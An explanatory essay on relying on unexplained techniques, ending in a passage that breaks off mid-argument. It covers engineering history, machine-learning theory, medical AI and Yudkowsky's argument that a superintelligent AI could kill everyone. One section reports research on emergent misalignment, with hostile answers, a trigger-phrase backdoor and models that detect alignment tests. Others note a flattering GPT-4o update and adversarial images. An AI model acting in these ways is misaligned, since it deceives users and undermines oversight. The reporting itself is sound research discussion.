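Mars Observer never reached its destination. On August 21, 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, it was supposed to pressurize its fuel tanks. Controllers had it turn off its transmitter first to protect the equipment, and they never heard from it again. The head of the investigation told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that there was "no hard evidence to investigate". His board considered 60 possible failures and eliminated most of them. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* gives the one it thought most probable:

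1. During the eleven-month flight, a little of one propellant, nitrogen tetroxide, leaked past valves that were supposed to stop it.
2. When the tanks were pressurized, it met the other propellant in the titanium tubing, and the two ignited.
3. The tubing burst, and the escaping propellant sent the spacecraft into a spin and damaged its electrical parts.

Managers postponed pressurizing the tanks, which they had planned to do five days after launch, because other spacecraft had run into trouble by doing it early. This was sensible given that experience, but the delay took this spacecraft outside the tested range. Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) notes that the propulsion system came from a satellite built to orbit the Earth and was not designed to wait for months in space. The chemistry was well known, but the engineers had apparently missed that the length of the wait mattered.

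### The Wright brothers

LeCun lists the airplane among inventions that came before their theory, and Wilbur and Orville Wright did lack an adequate theory of flight. But they could not simply build airplanes and see which ones flew, because a crash could kill the pilot. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the time, had died in a crash in 1896.

The Wright brothers began in 1899 with a kite, which they used to test steering by twisting the wings. In 1900 they built a glider large enough to carry a man, but mostly flew it as a kite, without a pilot. When they flew it themselves, they stayed low over sand and faced into a strong wind, so that they moved slowly over the ground. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. One of those figures, a coefficient for air pressure usually credited to John Smeaton, was about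 50 percent too high.

In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wing shapes in it. If a wing performed badly, they lost only a piece of sheet metal. They used the results to design a new glider, and in 1902 they made at least 700 flights with it to learn control before adding an engine. On December 17, 1903, their powered airplane flew four times, and the longest flight lasted 59 seconds.

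The Wrights learned by trial and error, but mostly not on the airplane itself. They split the problem into lift, control and power, and found a cheap or fairly safe way to work on each. Flying was still dangerous. In 1908 a propeller broke while Orville was flying with a passenger, Thomas Selfridge, who died in the crash.

### Rockets built to be lost

Some engineers avoid the problem by planning their projects so that they can continue after a failure. In April 2023 SpaceX launched its first complete Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, with nobody aboard. It damaged its launch pad and blew up about four minutes after liftoff. The company had collected measurements until near the end of the flight, and it had more rockets under construction. On the fifth flight, in October 2024, the launch tower caught the returning booster in its mechanical arms.

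Launching rockets and learning from their failures is a good way to develop them, and probably a faster one than trying to foresee every problem. Rocket engineers still use a great deal of theory, but they can learn from a flight what the theory leaves out. This approach requires a supply of vehicles, instruments that record what went wrong, a way to keep people out of danger, and enough money to keep trying. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008, and Elon Musk has said that the fourth, successful attempt was the last one the company could afford. By then, a program designed around repeated trials was in much the same position as a project that cannot survive a failed first attempt.

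### Substitutes for a second attempt

Engineers and physicists who had no full-scale failure to learn from combined theory with safety margins, tests of parts and a gradual approach. These precautions can do a lot to protect against errors in the theory. Fermi used nightly readings to correct his group's estimate of the pile's size, and the Wrights used a wind tunnel to correct figures they had trusted.

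A gradual approach, tests of parts and a safety margin all depend on some understanding of what could go wrong. A gradual approach is safe only if the danger grows gradually and shows up in something people are measuring. Fermi had good reason to expect this of his reactor, but a column gives much less warning before it buckles. Tests of parts are useful only if they include the conditions that will matter later, such as eleven months in space. A margin has to be in the quantity that turns out to matter, as it was with the extra fuel tubes at Hanford.

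The theory does not have to be complete. The Wright brothers managed with measurements and a few simple principles, partly because they could survive most of their mistakes. The Manhattan Project physicists had to rely much more on their calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because they could not ignite a small part of it as a test and then stop the reaction.

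## How much of machine learning is still unexplained?

Before his crew moved the control rod, Fermi could calculate where the pen recording his reactor's activity would level off. Developers of neural networks can similarly predict, fairly well, how far a network's average error will fall if they make it larger and train it on more data. They are much worse at predicting what the larger network will be able to do, or which inputs it will get wrong.

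### What the developers know

Developers can inspect a network's training data and every one of its parameters, or weights, and they know the rule that adjusts the weights during training. In its simplest form it is

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Simon and colleagues think few other fast-moving sciences have such open access to what they study.

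Researchers can only partly explain why a trained network does well on inputs it has never seen. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of 50,000 small photographs a random label from ten categories. With no real pattern to find, their network could learn the labels only by memorizing them. It learned every one, but did no better than guessing on new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same network got about 86 percent of new photographs right. The training rule only reduces errors on the training photographs, and memorizing would have been enough for that in both cases. The rule alone therefore doesn't explain why training on real data usually produces a network that also does well on new inputs.

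Researchers have no general method for finding out what a trained network has learned or when it will fail. An explanation in the sense used here has to include when the network will fail, so nobody has explained any large network.

### Five signs of a theory

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory is nevertheless emerging. They call it learning mechanics, because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe how things move. They offer five lines of evidence:

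1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, the network can learn the patterns in its data independently of each other. In the simplest case, the amount a that it has learned of a pattern of strength s grows at the rate 2a(s − a). A pattern twice as strong therefore takes about half as long to learn. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.
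2. Networks become easier to describe if one imagines infinitely many units in each layer. Theorists found that such networks can learn in two different ways, and then saw the same difference in small ones. In one experiment, a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters scaled its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. When they scaled it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.
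3. Some overall quantities follow simple rules. Picture the error as a valley whose sides have curvature c. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In experiments with three kinds of network, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.
4. Theory can help engineers choose settings. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a huge network is expensive. A method called μP rescales the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one.
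5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

The fourth result comes closest to doing what Rankine's formula did for shipbuilders. But Simon and colleagues admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of deep learning, and they write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". Rahimi made the same complaint in 2017.

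Simon and colleagues accept that tracking each weight in a neural network is probably hopeless, but they point out that physicists have a good law for the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They want a theory of averages and other large-scale quantities, and they compare a theory that described everything to a map the size of the world. This is a good answer to people who think neural networks are too complicated for any theory, but Simon and colleagues also concede that their theory would be too low-level to settle, by itself, what a network's internal activity means.

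### Are the best abilities unexplainable?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes nearly the opposite view of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. The argument, published in March, is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, meaning that rules people can read describe what it does on every input.
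2. Those rules would amount to an expert system. Programmers built such systems in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning what they said into if-then rules.
3. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and the abilities that make language models better are the ones that rules cannot capture.

The history in step 3 is evidence that experts cannot write down much of what they know, as Polanyi thought. But it covers only the rules that people managed to write. The proof holds only if every readable set of rules that anyone could ever find, including by studying a trained network, would also fail to capture that knowledge.

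Researchers have found at least one such set of rules in a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers on a kind of clock face with 113 hours. It first memorized its examples and only much later began to get new sums right. They found that it was turning the numbers into angles and combining them with standard trigonometric formulas, such as

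cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nobody wrote this method into the network, yet people can read and check it. An ability can therefore be both learned from examples and explainable. Adding on a clock is far simpler than conversation, though, so this case does not show that anyone will explain a large model.

Cheng's first step also requires too much of an explanation. Carnot explained what limits a steam engine without listing what every engine would do, and an explanation of a language model could be useful without covering every input. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable for science and safety. The more modest claim that practice may stay ahead of theory indefinitely could well be true.

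### Batch normalization

Even a widely accepted explanation of a training method can be wrong. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced *Batch Normalization*, which let them train an image classifier to the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the steps it took without the method. For each unit, the method takes the outputs for a small batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their spread, then scales and shifts the result by two numbers that the network learns.

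As training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers receive inputs with a different average and spread and have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought batch normalization worked by reducing it. In his 2017 talk, Rahimi cited their explanation as one that the field repeated without a theorem or an experiment to support it.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained one network without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added just after each normalization. They changed the noise's average and spread at every step, so the later layers of the third network received less stable inputs than those of the first. If the accepted explanation were right, the third network should have trained slowly. It trained almost as fast as the second and much faster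 than the first.

They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the training rule can safely take larger steps. Researchers still debate whether this is the whole explanation. Engineers kept using the method, and their results did not depend on the original explanation being right. But that explanation did not help them find the method's limits. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) showed that batch normalization works badly with very small batches, because the average of two examples is a poor estimate of the average across all the examples.

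### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical rule relating a model's error to its size, training data and training computation. For language models the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39)/3, or 0.77. In practice models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

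Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, and the formula implied that a smaller model trained on more text would do better than Gopher with about the same computation. DeepMind built one and called it Chinchilla.

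| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total with 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla did outperform Gopher, so the rule held up when extrapolated to models much larger than most of those used to fit it. An earlier rule, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues derived from smaller models in 2020, had done less well. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about five and a half times larger but use less than twice as much text, whereas Hoffmann's group found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The formula is also less exact than it looks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered much of the data from a chart and found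 that the published constants fitted it poorly.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows why the loss follows power laws, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks. So nobody can predict from first principles where a scaling law will stop working.

The formula implies that progress should slow. Making Chinchilla ten times larger and training it on ten times as much data would take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss by 0.12. Doing the same again would lower it by only 0.06.

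### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as the source of the intelligence that other techniques mostly harness. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time models began solving open mathematics problems. This means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

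Most of that change is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. That factor depends on how one fits the lines, and a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

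The available record isn't enough to determine whether the scaling law failed here, though this looks like a clear failure. A scaling law relates loss to computation, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka wished the company had plotted it against computation. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI moved faster along the old curve by using more computing power or found better methods that put it on a new curve.

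Alternatively, the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). This fits what is known of Anthropic's record, published on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR sees a less distinct acceleration in that record, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The acceleration is probably real, but if it reflects a year of catching up, it is weak evidence about the pace in later years.

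Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs. METR found no matching acceleration in two such indexes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI released the record.

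### Looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to find which internal parts of a network produce its abilities. Individual neurons are the obvious place to start, but they often seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

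Researchers have trained a second network to separate the combined activity of many neurons in a model into "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature influenced the model's output rather than merely accompanying it. But the extracted features did not account for all of the model's activity.

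Even with a complete list of features, researchers would still have to find out how the features work together to produce an answer. Simon and colleagues point out that this research also rests on often unstated assumptions. One is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, roughly a fixed pattern across many neurons. Another is that the parts responsible for an ability are in particular places rather than spread through the whole network. Simon and colleagues want theorists to make such assumptions precise and challenge them where necessary.

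Researchers describe this kind of interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgment. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, whom Cheng quotes, once compared the situation to routinely flying 747s while knowing only as much about aviation as the Wright brothers did.

### Insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how little anyone can predict about training. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

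On eight selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, and some of these answers called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent. The researchers also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code and behaved normally. The other learned from the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user had requested the code for a computer security class, and it behaved almost normally. The apparent intention to deceive therefore seems to have mattered, since the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change.

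The team found the effect by accident, and other researchers they surveyed before publication rated it very surprising. Testing might not have revealed it either. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and it rarely gave hostile answers without that phrase. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) also found in *Measuring alignment eval tells* that recent models are increasingly able to recognize tests of their alignment.

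Interpretability research later partly explained this behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared models' internal features before and after the extra training on bad code. One feature, which in ordinary text was most active for morally dubious characters, had become stronger. Strengthening it in a normal model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a retrained model reduced them. Apparently the training had strengthened a general kind of character along with a habit of writing bad code. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the effect. Developers can now monitor that feature in new models, although they learned to look for it only after the behavior had appeared.

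## Do the precedents justify relying on machine learning models nobody can explain?

Developers cannot say when a large neural network will fail, but in 1846 nobody could have said when ether would fail either. Defenders of machine learning often make comparisons of this kind, as LeCun did with his list of inventions that came before their theories. Spelled out, their argument goes roughly like this:

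1. People were right to use many techniques before anyone could explain them.
2. Machine learning models work in the same sense that those techniques did.
3. Whatever made it right to use those techniques is also true of machine learning models.
4. So people are justified in using machine learning models that nobody can explain.

The history supports the first step, but it doesn't justify relying on every unexplained technique. Doctors bled patients for two thousand years, and lists of successful techniques leave out most of the failures. With both ether and Cornish mine engines, people could see the results and bear the failures. Ether was worth using because a surgeon could tell within minutes whether it had worked, and because the alternative was to operate on a conscious patient. Mine owners could judge an engine by its coal bill, and a wasteful one cost them only money.

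Some uses of machine learning meet the same conditions. Independent programs checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, and the Lean community then certified it, so mathematicians did not have to take it on trust. A person who dictates a letter can see when the software types the wrong word. But a hospital that uses a model to rank patients by their risk of dying may never learn which scores were wrong, because treatment changes what happens to the patients. Machine learning "works" in a different sense in each case, so its defenders have to argue for each use separately.

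### Pursuing a method and relying on it

The precedents make it much easier to justify working on an unexplained method to see how far it goes than to justify relying on its results to decide something that matters.

LeCun mostly objected to researchers dropping neural networks for lack of guarantees, and the networks' success since then suggests he was right. A researcher who pursues a bad idea loses time and money and then stops, and one large success can make up for many such losses. So even a list that leaves out the failures is useful to researchers, because it shows how large the prize can be. But someone who relies on a method needs to know how often it fails. In the invented example of 1,000 techniques, one that looked successful had a 39 percent chance of being sound, which might delight a funding agency but shouldn't reassure a patient.

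Relying on a method also tends to put the risk on other people. Passengers on the western steamboats did not choose the boiler, and Rahimi was worried about people in the same position when he brought up health care. The line between studying a method and relying on it isn't sharp. Cornish engineers learned most of what they knew from engines in daily service, and some research can do irreversible harm.

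### London's case for accuracy

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published an influential defense of relying on unexplained models in medicine. He starts with Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. Having both is best, and London thinks structural engineers have both, because they can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load and give reasons for each part of the design. The collapses of the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges suggest that this is a little generous. In his view, critics of medical AI expect doctors to meet the same standard, although medical knowledge of causes is far too patchy for that.

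Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before Vane discovered how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize patients' moods for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors also cannot fully explain their own judgment. A doctor treating an old patient with several diseases has to go beyond what any trial has tested, and the reasons she gives afterward may not be the ones that led to her decision.

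London adds that plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A supplements to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped their trial early because more of the people taking them got cancer and died. Encainide also had a plausible rationale, and more of the patients who took it died.

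London therefore wants regulators to ask for proof of accuracy instead of an explanation. If a model detects more disease than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a simpler one will miss patients it could have treated. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". But he sets a strict standard for developers, who should name the specific task a model is for, test it on several sets of data to find where it stops being accurate, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial. They should then keep its use within the range they tested and continue auditing it.

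At least one model has come close to meeting this standard. A Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists after an AI had sorted them by risk. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which screening may have missed, were slightly rarer with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but chance could explain that difference.

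Most models have much less supporting evidence. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 medical AI devices that the FDA had cleared. The developers of 126 had submitted only studies of past records, and 93 of the 130 had no public report of testing at more than one site.

### What happens at the next hospital

A test at one site can mislead because hospitals differ in ways that nobody thinks to list. Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but when Andrew Wong and colleagues checked about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, they got 63 percent. At a typical setting for alerts, the model missed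 two-thirds of the sepsis cases while flagging 18 percent of all stays.

In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also in Michigan, counted only the model's scores from before doctors had recognized the sepsis. The success rate fell to about half, no better than guessing. Apparently the scores had reflected signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered.

Such drops are common. In 2022 Alice Yu and colleagues collected 86 deep learning models for reading medical scans that researchers had tested on outside data. On that data, 81 percent did at least a little worse than on the original data, and 24 percent did worse by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues traced one drop to its cause. Their network, trained to find pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems, had learned to identify almost perfectly which system an image came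 from. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the images from one system and only about 1 percent from the other, so identifying the source was enough for a good score, but it didn't help at a third hospital.

A hospital that buys a model often extrapolates beyond the model's training data without knowing it. This is much less of a problem with aspirin, because patients in Michigan and Sweden have much the same enzymes.

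### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often rely on unexplained models when they don't need to. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Epic's sepsis model was a black box because Epic kept it secret, although its formula was fairly simple. With an interpretable model, people can follow how it gets from the facts to the answer.

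Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 facts. Rudin and her collaborators had a computer search Florida records for the best short set of rules. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS.

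Neither was very accurate, but a defendant can check the short rules. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found that one of the answers behind his COMPAS score was wrong. He could not show the parole board how much the error mattered, because the company kept the weight of each answer secret.

Rudin also distrusts programs that generate explanations for a black-box model after the fact. An explanation that always matched the model's behavior would make the model unnecessary, but one that matches 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

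London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. London objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, and Rudin argues that people seldom have to. She is probably right about many problems where the data comes in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. But nobody has readable rules that answer questions in English as well as the best neural networks do. Rudin's proposal would allow those networks, because it forbids a black box only where an interpretable model does equally well.

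They differ more over a case from the 1990s, in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. A simpler model trained on the same records contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same rule, along with other patterns they could not see, and decided not to use the network.

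London replies that the prediction was correct, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. That is right, but someone has to notice the mistake. More tests on hospital records would not have exposed it, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. A trial could have exposed it only by withholding that care from some asthmatics. The researchers found the danger without harming patients, by reading one rule.

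### Drugs stay the same, but models change

Another weakness of London's comparison with drugs is that models and the data they receive can change. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, so a trial from twenty years ago is still evidence about it. A developer may replace a model several times a year. Even if the model stays fixed, its data will change as hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because Covid patients kept triggering them.

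An update can also have effects that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had both given good results.

In some ways, though, a model is easier to control than a drug. Developers can freeze one version and run the next on thousands of old cases overnight, which nobody can do with a new pill. The FDA lets makers of medical AI get advance approval for a plan that specifies what they will change and how they will test it. Such a plan covers many of the changes developers make themselves, but they may never learn that a hospital's patients have changed.

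### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that people should sometimes use answers before they can explain them, but he thinks they take on what he calls intellectual debt. He adapted the term from "technical debt," which programmers take on when they patch a system in a hurry and leave it harder to understand. After a routine software update went wrong at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012, millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments while the bank spent days looking for the cause.

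With intellectual debt, people depend on more and more answers that they cannot check against a theory. They build other systems on those answers, and the experts who used to do the work move on to other things. A theory can also give people early warning, because they notice when its predictions start to fail. Without one, they may notice nothing until a bad answer does damage.

Several unexplained systems that feed one another are worse than one alone, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Zittrain gives the example of a biology book that Amazon listed in 2011 for about $1.7 million. One seller set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268, which would take a $100 book past $1.7 million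 in 41 rounds.

Both pricing rules are easy to explain, so this is not an example of harm from unexplained programs. But testing either rule by itself would not have revealed the problem. The biologist Michael Eisen found the cause by comparing the prices over several days. The cause would have been much harder to find if two neural networks had set the prices.

Zittrain also expects people to exploit the gaps. Students at MIT imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole. They also painted a model turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle. Other researchers have reversed a program's classification of a skin growth as cancerous or benign, and someone who wanted an insurer to pay for treatment would have a motive to do the same. Ordinary testing offers little protection because such images rarely occur unless someone makes them.

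Aspirin is one of Zittrain's examples of "intellectual debt" because it was used for about a century before anyone could explain how it worked. He dates the explanation to 1995, the year of the crystal structure, although Vane had explained much of the mechanism in 1971. The comparison only partly supports him. Aspirin did have a hidden risk, Reye's syndrome, but researchers found it by counting cases rather than by studying the mechanism. Careful surveillance may therefore be more urgent than finding the mechanism.

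In other ways, aspirin makes intellectual debt look less risky than it is in machine learning. Attackers can profit from finding inputs that make a model fail, but nobody profits from finding a patient whom aspirin will poison. Models can also take in each other's output, whereas one patient's response to aspirin does not become part of the next patient's dose. Drugs do interact, but usually within one body, and pharmacists keep lists of combinations to avoid. Zittrain similarly proposes keeping track of where people rely on unexplained answers from machine learning, and depositing the data and algorithms behind widely used systems where academics can study them.

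### Acne prescriptions in Utah

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and discourages black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but it does not discourage every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. Utah has begun to test an autonomous system. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, started a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

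The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, meaning ones that patients put on their skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a clinician handles any other medication, and the company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how physicians' checks will loosen:

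| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | A 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To reach the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

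These checks can work without anyone knowing how the AI reaches its decisions. The short list probably protects patients most, because dermatologists already know what the drugs do, and the wrong cream can do only limited damage. Mistaking another disease for acne would be a worse error.

Meeting the thresholds is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the AI agrees with physicians in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. If 500 patients go without a serious injury, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 170. Agreement with doctors also doesn't prove the AI is right, since a program trained on medical records from 1820 would have recommended bloodletting, as doctors did then. This is less of a concern here because doctors have decades of evidence on the treatments.

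The Utah Department of Commerce describes a stricter standard for a separate pilot in which an AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. That standard requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. The difference is reasonable because an error could do more harm to a psychiatric patient, and because two good dermatologists might well choose different creams for the same patient.

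The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from implying that the state endorses the technology and from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The risk of liability gives the company a reason to look for problems that a small sample would miss.

Critics object most to the later stages. The consumer group Public Citizen complained in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs let human review become "episodic rather than continuous". Suppose the acne app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are badly wrong. A random sample of 100 would include at least one bad prescription in only 19 percent of months. Physicians would also see cases with side effects, but only if someone reported the side effects.

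Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the state's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

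## How does the lesson change when a failure cannot be undone?

If reviewers in Utah find that the AI has been prescribing the wrong acne creams, the state can end the pilot and the patients can switch creams. People corrected most unexplained techniques this way, though often only after some users had died. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that AI will eventually become too powerful to correct this way. He thinks that if it goes wrong then, it will kill everyone, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

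### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task. He set it out in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and defended it in his 2026 essay on irretrievability, which also discusses Viking 1 and Mars Observer. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training can leave an AI with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended. Researchers call the problem of preventing this alignment.
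2. Developers can afford mistakes with a weak AI, because it could not kill everyone even if it tried.
3. At some point they will run an AI that could. They cannot have tried their methods on such a system before, since a failed trial would have been fatal.
4. So methods that they learned on weak systems must work on a dangerous one the first time they rely on them there.

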